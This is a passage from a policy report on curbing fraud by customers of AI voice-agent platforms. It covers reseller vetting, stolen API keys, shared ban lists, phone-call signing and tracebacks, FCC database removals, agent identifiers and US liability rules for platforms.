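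Contract terms have done little to stop unofficial resale. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that repackaged free access to AI services, and 93% of the projects appeared in 2026. The researchers could obtain the terms of 62 of the services, and 58 of these explicitly prohibited at least one practice the projects relied on.

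#### What an official reseller should do

A platform can require an official reseller to identify its clients, keep the evidence and produce it on request. Phone companies have a similar duty to vet the other providers whose calls they accept. The reseller should also ask what each client's agents will do, as the platform would ask a direct customer.

The platform can go further by having the reseller label each request with a code for the client who made it, like OpenAI's safety identifiers. The platform can then group alarms by client. It can also cap each new code, so that a new client can't immediately use the reseller's high calling limit. If the platform allows new customers 50 calls, it can apply the same cap to each new code.

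The reseller has to assign these codes itself. *KeyPooling* (2026) tested how well the relay software NewAPI kept different clients' stored prompts apart. The separation held when the relay created the identifier but failed when a client supplied a forged one. The experiment concerned privacy, but the same weakness would let a banned client return under a new code.

A dishonest reseller could still invent codes for clients that do not exist, so the platform should pick some codes at random, ask for those clients' documents and contact a few of the businesses directly. The codes don't need to contain names. The reseller can keep the list that matches codes to clients and disclose an entry only when the platform has a reason to ask. Honest clients then don't have to send their passports to every company in the chain.

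None of this applies to unofficial resellers, which have no agreement requiring them to identify anyone. A platform has to find their accounts by linking them to each other, then close them.

### Stolen keys

Anyone who holds a customer's API key can send requests as that customer, as happened in the thefts that led to Microsoft's lawsuit over its Azure OpenAI service. Businesses can expose a key through carelessness, for example by leaving it in published code. The National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI can find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. A customer can also give its key to a dishonest intermediary. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey of 428 services that pass requests to AI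 models, 18 of which misused credentials that customers sent through them.

Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with short-lived credentials. The customer's software proves its identity to the platform and receives a token that expires after a set time and permits only certain actions. If the platform allows one call a minute, a thief who steals a one-hour token can make at most 60 calls. A thief who steals a permanent key with a limit of 100 calls a day could make 3,000 if nobody noticed for 30 days. A token that permits only reading call records would not let the thief make any calls.

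Short-lived tokens do not remove the problem entirely, because the customer's software needs a longer-lasting secret to request new ones, and a thief who steals that secret can keep renewing access. The secret is easier to protect than a key sent with every request, but the platform still has to watch for sudden changes in how the account is used and let the customer cancel the secret immediately.

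Stolen keys can also cause software to link the accounts of unrelated victims. A thief with keys from ten clinics may use them all from one network address with the same script, so the clinics will look like a fraud ring. Before banning a linked group, staff should check whether its members had separate, ordinary histories until the suspicious activity began. If they did, the platform should cancel the keys, keep the accounts open and phone the clinics, because their appointment reminders will stop until they install new keys.

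### Sharing information about banned customers

A customer that one platform bans can apply to another the same day, and the second platform will see only a new business with no record. Companies could make this harder by telling each other whom they have banned. Industry partners helped Anthropic attribute some of the copying campaigns, which shows that pooled evidence can reveal things that one company's records do not. Trust-and-safety staff interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) wanted wider cooperation of this kind, and the paper suggests that phone companies, banks, technology platforms and the police could share more data about scams.

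The most useful record would contain the company's name, the payment details or other features that linked its accounts, the type and date of the violation, and the strength of the evidence. A recipient can then look for the same features among its own customers, including those that use a different name.

The main danger is that one platform's mistake could shut an honest business out of the whole market. In the earlier example, a ban would cost an honest customer $20,000, so the platform had to be at least 80% sure of fraud before imposing one. If every competitor copied the ban, that cost might rise to $100,000, and the platform would need to be about 95% sure. The shared ban might also prevent more fraud, which would lower the threshold again. Companies can avoid much of this risk by treating another company's ban as a reason to check more closely and then making their own decision.

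#### Privacy

A shared ban record can make companies suspicious of a small business owner they have never dealt with. Platforms could scramble email addresses and phone numbers before sharing them. This would protect people who are not customers of the receiving company, unless that company already has a long list of phone numbers that it could scramble in the same way and check for matches. Records should expire, and a platform that reverses a ban should have to notify everyone it told about it.

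Customers also need to know who might receive their data. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) compared six AI companies' policies on passing users' information to the authorities. Four companies said they might make such reports, while Google and xAI had only general disclosure provisions that did not specify the recipients. An operator could not tell from such a vague policy whether its name could reach a rival platform. If platforms shared features of an account instead of its transcripts, they would at least avoid passing on the conversations of the people it called.

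#### Competition

Competitors that agree not to serve a customer may break antitrust law, and a shared list could also reveal who their customers are. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has an agreement under which AI companies share safety information. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that the agreement lacks the legal protection companies would need to share competitively sensitive details.

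*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes an antitrust exemption modeled on a 2015 US law that protects companies from antitrust claims when they share information about cybersecurity threats. That law concerns threats to information systems, so it might cover stolen API keys, but a phone scam that deceives a person without attacking a computer could fall outside it. Voice platforms would therefore probably need a broader exemption.

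Even with an exemption, large platforms could use a shared list against smaller ones, for example by denying them access. A start-up that couldn't see the list would attract the customers that other platforms had banned. An independent body could run the list, admit any platform that met its privacy rules, and share facts about violations without recommending that anyone refuse service.

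## Tracing calls and cutting off phone providers

US phone companies already have a system for dealing with bad customers who move from one company to another. They can label a call with the name of the company that put it on the network, trace the call back to that company, and all block that company's calls. Most of the system dates from 2021, so there is some evidence of how well it works.

### Signing a call

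Phone companies without an exemption had to adopt the STIR/SHAKEN signing standards on their internet-based networks by June 30, 2021. The originating provider uses a private key to sign the record containing its grade for the call. The recipient's phone company uses the matching public key to check that nobody changed the record on the way.

The three grades, or attestation levels, work as follows.

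| Level | Does the provider know the customer? | Does it know that the customer may use the number? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | A clinic calls from a number its phone company assigned to it |
| B | Yes | No | The clinic shows a number from another company without proving it may use it |
| C | No | No | A call arrives from abroad with no reliable information about the caller |

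To sign calls, a phone company needs a certificate from one of 11 approved certification authorities. It must first get a token from the company iconectiv, which issues one to each phone company that meets conditions set by an industry body called the Governance Authority. Certificates expire, so a company that loses its token eventually loses its ability to sign, though it can still send unsigned calls. In May 2026 the FCC proposed making phone companies block unsigned internet calls at every point along the route, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

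Even the highest grade, an A, is weak evidence that a caller is honest. According to comments cited in the FCC's May proposal, 89.4% of calls from the ten largest sources of robocalls carried an A. Some of those grades may have been false, as Lingo Telecom's were in the New Hampshire case. Others were probably correct, because a fraudster can rent a real number and have the right to use it. Assuming that 80% of lawful calls also carry an A, the grade raises the odds that a call came from one of those ten sources by a factor of only about 1.1.

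The signature is more useful after the call, when investigators want to know where it came from.

### Following a call back

In a traceback, investigators follow a suspicious call back through the phone companies that carried it. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium registered with the FCC, runs most tracebacks. It starts with an example of the call, perhaps from a complaint or from a phone line set up to attract scammers. It asks the recipient's phone company which company handed over the call, then repeats the question with each company until it reaches the originating provider. If the call came from abroad, the trail in the United States ends at the gateway provider, the first US company to receive it.

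Each company must answer within 24 hours, so a call that passed through five companies could take up to five days to trace. A fraudster could make many more calls in that time. A signature can shorten the search because it identifies the company that signed the call. In July 2026 the FCC asked how long a typical traceback takes and how much faster it would be if every company joined the group's automated process.

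The last answer matters most because it comes from the originating provider, the only one that knows the customer. But that provider can respond on time without naming the customer. When the group asked Belthrough, a small phone company in Colorado, about scam calls it had carried, the company listed itself as the "calling party" and left out the customer's name.

### The Robocall Mitigation Database

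The FCC can punish a company like this by removing it from the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public register that opened in 2021. Every phone company that carries US calls must file an entry with its business details, the state of its call signing and a plan for preventing illegal calls. Other phone companies may accept calls directly from a company only if it is on the register. When the FCC removes a company, the others have two business days to stop accepting its calls, except emergency calls.

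The penalty does not require collecting money or even finding the owner, so it avoids the main weakness of fines and indemnities. But it depends on the register's quality, which has been poor. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), one company had uploaded an unrelated tax document in place of its plan, and the FCC did not remove it until 2024.

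The first orders that could lead to removal named only seven companies, according to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *FCC Enforcement Bureau Orders 7 Providers to Show Cause*. The FCC has since acted on a much larger scale.

| Date | Companies removed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 6, 2025 | 185 | Deficient entries; all had appeared in at least one traceback |
| August 25, 2025 | 1,203 | Deficient entries |
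| March 12, 2026 | Belthrough | Ignored an FCC notice about illegal calls |
| June 12, 2026 | SK Teleco | Ignored an FCC order; poor answers to 16 tracebacks |
| September 2, 2026 | 14 | Deficient entries |
| November 13, 2026 | 8 | Ignored traceback requests |

The two orders of August 2025 account for 1,388 of the roughly 1,400 removals between January 2025 and July 2026. They followed a December 2024 warning to 2,411 companies (FCC, 2025), so about half of those companies could not or did not correct their entries in eight months.

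The larger August order is weaker evidence of success than its size suggests, because the FCC removed those 1,203 companies for missing paperwork and did not say how many illegal calls they had carried. Some may have carried none, and a company that had gone out of business would also have failed to reply. The smaller groups may matter more. All 185 companies in the first August order had appeared in a traceback as the originating provider, the gateway or a company that did not respond. Keith (2026) reported in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* that the eight companies removed in November had failed to answer repeated requests about suspected illegal calls.

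Removal can also hurt honest customers. A clinic may not learn that its phone company has been removed from the register until its calls stop going through, and two days is very little time to move to another company. The FCC has proposed making removed companies notify their customers. It also lets some companies back provisionally, although in March 2026 it told 35 of them to correct their entries or face removal again.

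### Six months to remove Belthrough

The FCC's *Final Determination Order and Removal Order* (2026) against Belthrough gives enough dates to show which steps took the most time. The traceback group had linked the company to recorded calls from people posing as internet service providers. The FCC then used its procedure for ordering phone companies to block another company's traffic. That procedure begins with a notice and two chances to respond.

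| Date | Event | Days since notice |
|---|---|---|
| September 10, 2025 | The FCC sends a notice about seven calls | 0 |
| September 24, 2025 | Belthrough misses the deadline to report back | 14 |
| November 21, 2025 | The traceback group gives the FCC records of at least nine more traced calls | 72 |
| February 19, 2026 | The FCC issues a first order and allows 14 days for a reply | 162 |
| March 12, 2026 | The FCC orders blocking and removes Belthrough from the register | 183 |
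| March 16, 2026 | Deadline for other phone companies to stop accepting its calls | 187 |

Belthrough signed for the notice but never replied to it. The nine later calls impersonated financial companies and border officials. Belthrough told the traceback group that "the customer has been notified to limit that traffic", which suggests it had asked the customer to reduce the scam calls rather than stop them.

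Belthrough's time to respond accounted for only 28 of the 183 days. Another 148 passed between the first missed deadline and the FCC's next order. The FCC now proposes to shorten the response period in its faster removal procedure from ten days to five, and asks whether it should be able to remove the worst offenders without one. Shorter periods would help somewhat, but in this case quicker action by the FCC's own staff would have saved far more time. The FCC says it needs analysts and lawyers to review entries, and that enforcement also takes significant staff time.

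Suspension would be a useful middle step. The FCC asks whether it should be able to suspend a company during an investigation, and whether other phone companies should then have to refuse that company's calls or just examine them more closely. If the FCC had suspended Belthrough when the first deadline passed, it could have stopped the company's calls more than five months earlier. Belthrough could have ended the suspension by replying.

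The rules let other phone companies block a company without waiting for the FCC to act, if they notify the FCC and explain why. But the National Consumer Law Center pointed out that the companies carrying SK Teleco's calls kept doing so after learning of the scams through numerous tracebacks.

### Vetting the company that hands over the call

A phone company that accepts another company's calls earns money from them, so it has a reason not to ask too many questions. The current rule tells phone companies to take reasonable steps to keep the companies that send them calls from sending a high volume of illegal ones, but does not specify the steps. The May 2026 proposal would remove the words about volume and add five duties:

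1. Collect the sending company's name, real address, finances and owners, and ask about investigations in the past five years.
2. Check that it has a proper entry in the database and follows other FCC rules.
3. Verify the information independently.
4. Monitor the calls it sends.
5. Refuse or end service if it is, or is likely to be, a source of illegal calls.

A phone company would do this before signing or renewing an agreement, and again whenever it received evidence of a problem. The base penalty would be $2,500 for each call that resulted from a failure to do so, the same amount the FCC has proposed for failing to know a customer.

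These duties are more detailed than the ones the FCC proposed for checking ordinary customers because, the FCC says, there are far fewer phone companies than customers to check. The database held 10,872 entries in April 2026, while Americans had about 471 million phone connections in 2024. Illegal calls also seem to come from a small number of companies. ZipDX, a company that analyzes robocalls, found that 25 phone companies accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it examined and 45 accounted for 90%. If its sample is typical, about a quarter of one percent of the companies in the database account for most illegal calls, and removing those 25 would prevent more of them than removing 1,200 others for bad paperwork.

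The FCC has begun to penalize companies for the calls they accept. It proposed a $4.5 million fine against Voxbeam Telecommunications for accepting suspicious calls from Axfone, a foreign company that was not in the database, according to Mintz's *Robocall Enforcement Continues Shift Upstream*. Some of those calls impersonated financial institutions. Voxbeam could have found that Axfone was unlisted just by looking up its name. Judging whether a listed company is likely to send illegal calls is much harder, and a large phone company might prefer to drop a small, honest one rather than pay for an investigation.

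#### Who can get phone numbers

Fraudsters also need numbers to call from. On November 19, 2026, the FCC voted to bar three Chinese firms, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, from obtaining US numbers directly, Mack (2026) reported in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*. The vote also restricted companies that use equipment from Huawei and ZTE, according to KFBK News Radio's *FCC Blocks Chinese Firms From U.S. Phone Number Access* (2026). Phillips said the aims were to prevent both scam calls and Chinese cyber espionage.

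The vote will probably do more for the second aim than the first. It covers direct access, and FCC Chairman Brendan Carr has said that most of the agency's robocall investigations involved resold numbers. A separate FCC proposal would ban reselling a number more than once, which would make it easier to find out who is using it. That proposal addresses ordinary phone fraud more directly, whatever country the caller is in.

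### Companies that return under new names

A removed company needs the FCC's permission to file again, but its owners can register a new company. In 2023 the FCC linked One Owl Telecom to two companies that had already received warnings. The three had different names but shared staff, internet addresses and customers. The FCC also suspects that some people file "dummy" entries for companies that do not really operate, to have a replacement ready when their first company is removed.

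Matching entries by address, phone number, email or owner would catch careless attempts. Software can also compare the plans that companies upload, since supposedly unrelated companies may have submitted the same text. But honest companies may also have matching plans because they hired the same consultant to write them. The FCC asks whether it should automatically reject an entry only when the match is very strong, which seems sensible if staff review weaker matches.

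In its July 2026 proposal, the FCC also considers barring owners and managers personally, for a fixed period or permanently. This would make it harder for the same people to return openly, but they could still use a relative's name. One of John Spiller's later companies, for example, listed his stepfather on its papers. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reports that attorneys general have also offered suggestions.

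#### Making a new company more expensive

Another idea is to require phone companies to get a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a set sum if the company does not. The bank would examine the company first, and the FCC could use the money to collect a court-ordered penalty. A company removed from the database would need a new letter to return.

Suppose a dishonest phone company earns $500 a day from illegal calls after the FCC first contacts it. In the 183 days that Belthrough's removal took, it would earn $91,500. The planned $100 filing fee would not discourage the company from starting again, but a $100,000 letter of credit might. If the FCC could remove the company in 30 days, it would earn only $15,000, and a much smaller letter of credit would be enough. Even then, the letter would deter the company only if it expected a court to order the penalty, because otherwise it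 would not lose the money.

A large letter of credit would also keep out honest start-ups. The FCC asks whether to waive it for companies that have operated for three years, but the agency would have to keep shelf companies from qualifying.

### Has enforcement reduced illegal calls?

There is no reliable count of illegal robocalls. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimates the total number of robocalls, including lawful ones such as appointment reminders. The FTC counts complaints, which depend on how willing people are to report calls.

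| Year | Robocalls of all kinds, YouMail estimate | Robocall complaints to the FTC, fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50.5 billion | 3.4 million |
| 2022 | 50.3 billion | 1.8 million |
| 2023 | 55.0 billion | 1.2 million |
| 2024 | 52.8 billion | 1.1 million |

Complaints fell by about two-thirds, while the number of robocalls rose slightly. Scam calls may have fallen while lawful calls increased. People may also have stopped complaining because it seemed pointless, or because their phones blocked or labeled more of the calls. Fraudsters may have moved to text messages, which would reduce complaints about calls without reducing fraud.

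Call signing spread over the same period, but probably did not cause most of the fall in complaints. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, found that roughly a quarter of calls still had a signature when they reached the recipient's phone company in 2022, and roughly two-fifths in 2024. Many of the others lost their signatures when they crossed older parts of the network. Most of the fall in complaints came between 2021 and 2022, when signatures were still uncommon. Calls can also decline for reasons unrelated to the rules. Before the signing deadline, YouMail's estimate fell from 58.5 billion in 2019 to 45.9 billion in 2020, when the pandemic closed many call centers.

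The best evidence that cutting off traffic works is the fall in robocalls about car warranties. In July 2022 the FCC told phone companies to stop carrying these calls from an operation that had placed more than five billion calls in three months, and it later reported that such calls had fallen by 99%. The economy and people's reporting habits can't easily explain a sudden drop in the targeted calls without a similar drop in robocalls overall. But the effect was limited, since YouMail's total for 2022 barely changed.

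Traceback results are harder to compare from year to year. A rise in completed tracebacks can mean that there were more illegal calls, that the group looked for more of them, or that more companies answered. The removals of August 2025 are also difficult to evaluate because 51 attorneys general sent warnings to 37 phone companies that same month, seven of which the FCC had already removed. Any change that autumn could have come from either action or from something else. The database has since grown to more than 11,000 entries, so the removals did not permanently shrink it. The November 2026 vote is too recent to have had a measurable effect.

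The FCC could learn more by following particular scams. If the traceback group recorded how often it found the same script before and after a provider was removed, and which companies carried it each time, the FCC could tell whether the scam had stopped or just moved to other providers. The group already collects much of this information.

### What AI services have and lack

Scam calls made by voice agents travel over the phone network, so phone companies can trace them like any other call. Other uses of AI agents have much less of this protection.

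| Feature | Phone calls | Accounts at AI companies | Agents acting online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common identifier | A phone number and, often, a signature | Each company uses its own account codes | Usually none that names the operator |
| Traceback body | Industry Traceback Group, with a 24-hour deadline | None; companies share information voluntarily | None |
| Network-wide penalty | Removal from the database | Each company bans only its own customers | Each website blocks only its own visitors |

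If an agent platform supplies the phone line, the originating provider may know only the platform, which then has to work out which operator made the call. The platform can do this if it keeps the time, the two phone numbers and the account for every call. It doesn't need to record the call itself, so it can keep these details for zero-retention customers too. Platforms should be ready to answer trace requests within the 24 hours that phone companies get.

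If the operator brings its own phone line, the traceback leads directly to the operator as the phone company's customer, and nobody may realize that an agent platform was involved. The phone company closes the line, but the operator can connect another one to the same agent. When a phone company finds a fraudulent voice agent, it should ask the customer which platform ran it and pass the complaint on to that platform.

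Some agent platforms may already be required to file in the database. The requirement covers companies that resell internet phone service without owning a network, whatever they call their product, and the FCC has asked how to make this clearer to them. A platform that sells calls along with its agents should find out whether it has to file, because if it was required to and didn't, other phone companies could suddenly start refusing its calls.

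An equivalent register for AI companies would have less force. Cutting off a phone provider works because its calls have to pass through another company to reach the person called, and that company must refuse them. A model developer can cut off an agent platform, but the platform can switch to a competitor or run an open model on its own computers. The obvious places for a similar check are the services an agent needs to affect other people, such as phone companies, email providers, banks and websites.

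#### Identifiers for agents

Those services would need to know whose agent they were dealing with. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone interacting with the system could use the identifier to look up information about it, including whom to contact if something went wrong. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers would be most useful where a system can have a large effect, for example when it makes payments or contacts people.

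Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard supported by Cloudflare and other companies, covers part of this for websites. An automated program signs each request, and the website checks the signature against a key published by the program's owner. The website can then recognize, for example, a particular company's shopping agent and treat it differently from an unknown program. But the signature alone may identify only the platform that runs the agent. To identify the operator as well, the platform would have to add a code for each customer, like the safety identifiers that OpenAI accepts.

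For phone calls, a platform could attach a similar code to the signed record. Someone who received a scam call could then report it without knowing which company ran the agent, and the traceback group could send the report to both the phone company and the platform. In October 2025, the FCC proposed that phone companies show a verified caller's name when they pass on an A grade. The name would help a patient recognize a clinic, but would not show whether an AI agent was speaking or which platform had supplied it.

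An agent identifier would have the same weakness as a signed call, because a platform could sign for customers it had never checked. It could also reduce privacy, because websites that received the same code for an operator could combine their records to follow everything its agents did. A platform could prevent this by giving each website a different code for the operator.

Fraudsters would leave the identifier out if they could, so its value depends on how services treat agents without one. Blocking all unidentified agents would shut out small developers and harmless older software. A bank could instead let an unidentified agent read its public pages but require an identifier before it opens an account or moves money.

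## When a platform is liable for its customer's fraud

Many of the checks described so far are voluntary for an agent platform. Its incentive to adopt them depends partly on whether it has to pay when a customer commits fraud. The US laws that could make it pay predate voice agents, so courts and regulators have to work out how they apply.

The same imaginary case can test each of them. A debt-collection company passes a platform's identity check with genuine papers and accepts its terms. It brings its own phone line, picks a stock voice and uploads 2,000 cell phone numbers. It instructs the agent to say that the person owes an old debt and must pay today. The debts don't exist, and nobody on the list agreed to the calls. The agent makes 100 calls a day. At the end of the fifth day, two people report the scam to the platform, which leaves the account open until the campaign finishes on the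 20th day.

A customer that commits fraud has clearly broken the law, but it may have no money and may have named a false owner, so its victims have a reason to sue the platform.

### Who makes a robocall

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), the main US robocall law, prohibits most calls to cell phones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the consent of the person called. The FCC confirmed in a February 2024 ruling that this wording covers AI voices. According to JD Supra, the FCC reasoned that such a voice is artificial because no person is speaking, and it made no exception for AI that imitates a live conversation. *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (Inside Global Tech, 2024) explains that the restrictions apply even if an employee steers the voice during the call. They therefore also apply to the fake debt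 collector's calls, even if its agent listens and replies.

At $500 for each illegal call, whoever made the calls could owe $1 million for the campaign. The TCPA applies to those who "make" or "initiate" a call but defines neither word. In 2015 the FCC said that a company does so if it takes the steps needed to physically place the call, or if it is so involved in placing a specific call that the law treats it as the caller. *Cunningham v. Montes*, a 2019 decision by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, lists seven factors from the FCC's order. The table applies them to the debt-collection case.

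| Factor | Facts of the case | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the message | The customer wrote the instructions, but the platform's software composed the sentences | Disputed |
| Control of timing | The customer started the campaign | Platform |
| Control of who gets the calls | The customer supplied the list | Platform |
| Whether the service only reacts to customers' orders | It does | Platform |
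| Help with faking caller ID | None | Platform |
| Help with hiding caller ID | None | Platform |
| Knowingly allowing unlawful use | Two complaints after the fifth day | People called, for later calls |

Most of the factors favor the platform, but a court weighs all the circumstances rather than counting factors. The Wisconsin judge concluded that the TCPA covers both companies that are deeply involved in specific calls and companies that knowingly let customers use a dialing system for illegal calls. Knowledge alone might therefore make the platform liable for $750,000 in damages for the 1,500 calls that followed the complaints.

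A newer problem is that a plaintiff could argue the platform controlled the message, because its software chose the words. The platform has the better argument in this case because the customer's instructions contained the lie. Its argument would be weaker if the customer had been honest and the agent had invented the debts.

#### Too much help and too little oversight

The Wisconsin case concerned Michael Montes, whose company sold access to another firm's dialing system. Customers had to promise to obey the TCPA, but Montes did not monitor whether they did. Customers usually chose the message, the timing and the phone numbers, but Montes took about a dozen support calls a day and sometimes loaded a customer's recording and numbers and started the campaign himself. The judge wrote that a dialing provider "cannot blithely sit back and blame his customers", and refused to rule in Montes's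 favor without a trial.

Montes had not kept records of the campaigns, so the plaintiff could not directly prove that any particular call had come through the service. The judge instead accepted circumstantial evidence that several of the callers had been Montes's customers. The judge also rejected a defense under Section 230, the law that protects online services from liability for what others publish on them, because the claim was about invading people's privacy, not publishing.

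In October 2025, a federal judge in Colorado let a similar claim proceed against the texting platform Woosender. The plaintiff alleged that Woosender not only supplied software but also set up campaigns for its customers and gave them "intimate support", according to TCPAWorld's *PLATFORM LIABILE FOR ILLEGAL CALLS* (2025). The judge ruled only that these allegations, if true, would be enough to hold Woosender liable. TCPAWorld, which promotes a law firm that represents such platforms, described a fine line between liability for too much involvement and for too little oversight.

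Montes and Woosender faced claims over help that got campaigns running, and neither decision treated a safety check as help. The decisions therefore give platforms little reason to avoid reviewing campaigns. A salesperson who improves the fake collector's script creates a much greater legal risk than a reviewer who rejects it.

In *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Steve Kramer* (2025), the suit over the fake Biden calls, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire refused to dismiss TCPA claims against Voice Broadcasting and Life, companies further along the chain. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that neither company had initiated the calls, but ruled that they could still be liable if they knew enough about the scheme and took enough part in it. The judge also cited a Florida case against a phone company that had kept carrying fraudulent calls after about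 250 notices.

The New Hampshire companies settled, so the court never decided how much knowledge was enough for liability. Two complaints are far fewer than 250 notices, but an agent platform with transcripts could have confirmed the complaints in minutes, which a phone company usually can't do.

#### A test that courts may now reject

These decisions relied on the FCC's reading of the TCPA, which the Wisconsin judge considered binding. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that the FCC's reading does not bind federal district courts, as TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) reported. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects the ruling to encourage defendants to dispute who "makes" a call.

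Some courts have already used this freedom. In July 2026 a federal appeals court held that text messages are not "telephone calls" for one type of TCPA claim, according to Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not "Telephone Calls"*.

The FCC's ruling on AI voices would probably hold up better in court than its test for platforms. The words "artificial voice" appear in the statute, and a synthetic voice fits their ordinary meaning. The platform test relies on the FCC's own idea that a company can make a call by being closely involved in someone else's, and a court could decide that only the customer made the fake collector's calls.

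The case against a model developer is weaker than the case against an agent platform, because a developer sees requests from many platforms and usually chooses neither the recipients nor the timing. A Virginia consumer nevertheless sued OpenAI and Twilio over marketing texts from a company, Fresh Start Group, and proposed to represent everyone in the United States who had received similar messages. TCPAWorld's *OPENAI LIABLE FOR ROBOCALLS/TEXTS* (2025) put the theoretical damages at more than a trillion dollars, based on a guess about how many messages use OpenAI's models. It predicted "massive hurdles" for the suit and no chance for so broad a group, but said the claim might have some merit if OpenAI knew or should have known about the illegal messages.

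### The FTC's theories

The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule prohibits companies from giving a telemarketer "substantial assistance or support" if they "know[] or consciously avoid[] knowing" that the telemarketer is breaking certain parts of the rule, as an FTC letter explains. Nixon Peabody's *FTC shuts down VoIP provider* (2019) describes the agency's first use of the rule against an internet phone company. In another case, the FTC accused TelWeb of supporting two repeat offenders who made billions of illegal calls. TelWeb paid $1.35 million and agreed to stop serving customers that use automatic dialers, according to MS Law Group's *FTC Targets VoIP Service Provider for Role in Alleged Unlawful Phone Calls*.

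A platform that runs the agent and dials the numbers surely gives substantial support. After the fifth day, it would also struggle to explain why nobody had opened a transcript. But the rule covers calls that sell something or ask for a charitable donation, and the fake collector only demands payment of a debt, so the rule may not apply. It would apply more clearly if the agent offered to settle the debt for a fee.

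The FTC Act has no such gap, because it prohibits deceptive practices in commerce generally. Under a theory called "means and instrumentalities", a company breaks the act if it gives others the means to deceive the public. The FTC has taken conflicting positions on how far this theory reaches.

#### The Rytr order and its reversal

Rytr sells an AI writing service that once included a tool for drafting customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool's likely only use was to produce fake reviews, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled in December 2024 and accepted a ban on offering any such tool. Two FTC commissioners dissented.

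One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC canceled the order, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which the theory has been accepted:

- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material.
- The product is deceptive by nature.
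- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive people.

The FTC found that Rytr fit none of them. The tool could produce an honest first draft, and the complaint had not shown that anyone published a fake review or that Rytr knew of one. Ferguson argued that under the original theory, the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones would be equally liable.

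The comparison with pencils is much less convincing for a voice agent, because a pencil maker loses control of a pencil once it is sold, while a platform runs every call on its own computers and can stop the next one. But the reversal would still protect the platform at the start of the debt-collection campaign, because a voice agent has many honest uses and the customer wrote the false story.

After the complaints, the platform arguably had reason to know. The "reason to know" standard is easier to meet than conscious avoidance because it can cover a platform that was merely careless. The FTC's current leadership may not want to apply it broadly, but later leadership could, since the agency, not a court, made the reversal.

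### Whether a platform is an originating provider

The FCC's know-your-customer duty does not depend on proof that a company knew about fraud. The FCC's 2026 proposal defines a voice service provider as any entity that originates, carries or terminates voice calls over traditional, internet or mobile networks, but it requires customer checks only from providers that originate calls.

In the debt-collection case, the originating provider is the phone company that supplied the customer's line, not the platform. This is less clear if a platform sells phone service together with its agents, because the customer could see the platform as a provider even though another company puts the calls onto the network. The FCC's separate proposal to reserve the word "origination" for companies that use their own facilities would exclude most of these platforms, but not one that owned the equipment connecting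 its calls to the public network.

So a typical voice-agent platform probably does not count, at least when the customer brings the phone line. At the proposed base penalty of $2,500 per call, the phone company could face $5 million for the fake collector's 2,000 calls, while the platform would face nothing under this rule. The phone company could try to recover the money through an indemnity, but only from its own customer, the fake collector. The FCC also asks whether other phone companies should have to block an originating provider that fails to know its customers. Such a requirement could push phone companies to ask customers which platform they use.

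### When ignorance pays

For a platform that is not an originating provider, much of the risk depends on what it knew. Monitoring can stop fraud, but it also creates records that a plaintiff can use to prove knowledge. The platform's expected liability is roughly

N × D × k

where N is the number of fraudulent calls, D is the damages for each call, and k is the chance that a court finds that the platform knew enough.

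Suppose nobody had complained about the fake collector. If the platform did not monitor its customers, all 2,000 calls would go out, but the chance that it would be found to have known about the fraud might be only 5%. At $500 per call, its expected liability would be $50,000. Now suppose its software raised an alarm almost immediately, but staff took four days to close the account. Only 400 calls would go out, but the ignored alarm might raise the chance to 50%, and the expected liability would be $100,000. Monitoring would prevent 1,600 calls but double the platform's expected liability.

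These probabilities are guesses, but the example shows that delay is a large part of the problem. If staff closed the account within a day, the expected liability would fall to $25,000, half of what it would be without monitoring. If they took two days, or 200 calls, the two policies would cost the same. A platform that monitors its customers therefore needs enough staff to act quickly on what it finds.

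#### Liability for deliberate avoidance

Treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge raises the cost of not monitoring. If it raised the chance of liability for an unmonitored campaign from 5% to 20%, not monitoring would cost $200,000, and even the slow platform would do better to monitor.

But a court needs evidence that the platform suspected something and chose not to find out. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, the Supreme Court said that a willfully blind defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid learning of it. The FTC's telemarketing rule is worded differently but raises a similar difficulty. A platform that received two complaints and left the transcripts unread fits the description fairly well, but one that never built a monitoring system may not, especially if it can say it wanted to protect customers' privacy. The doctrine therefore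 works best after the first warning, and would do little about the fake collector's first 500 calls.

#### A duty of reasonable care

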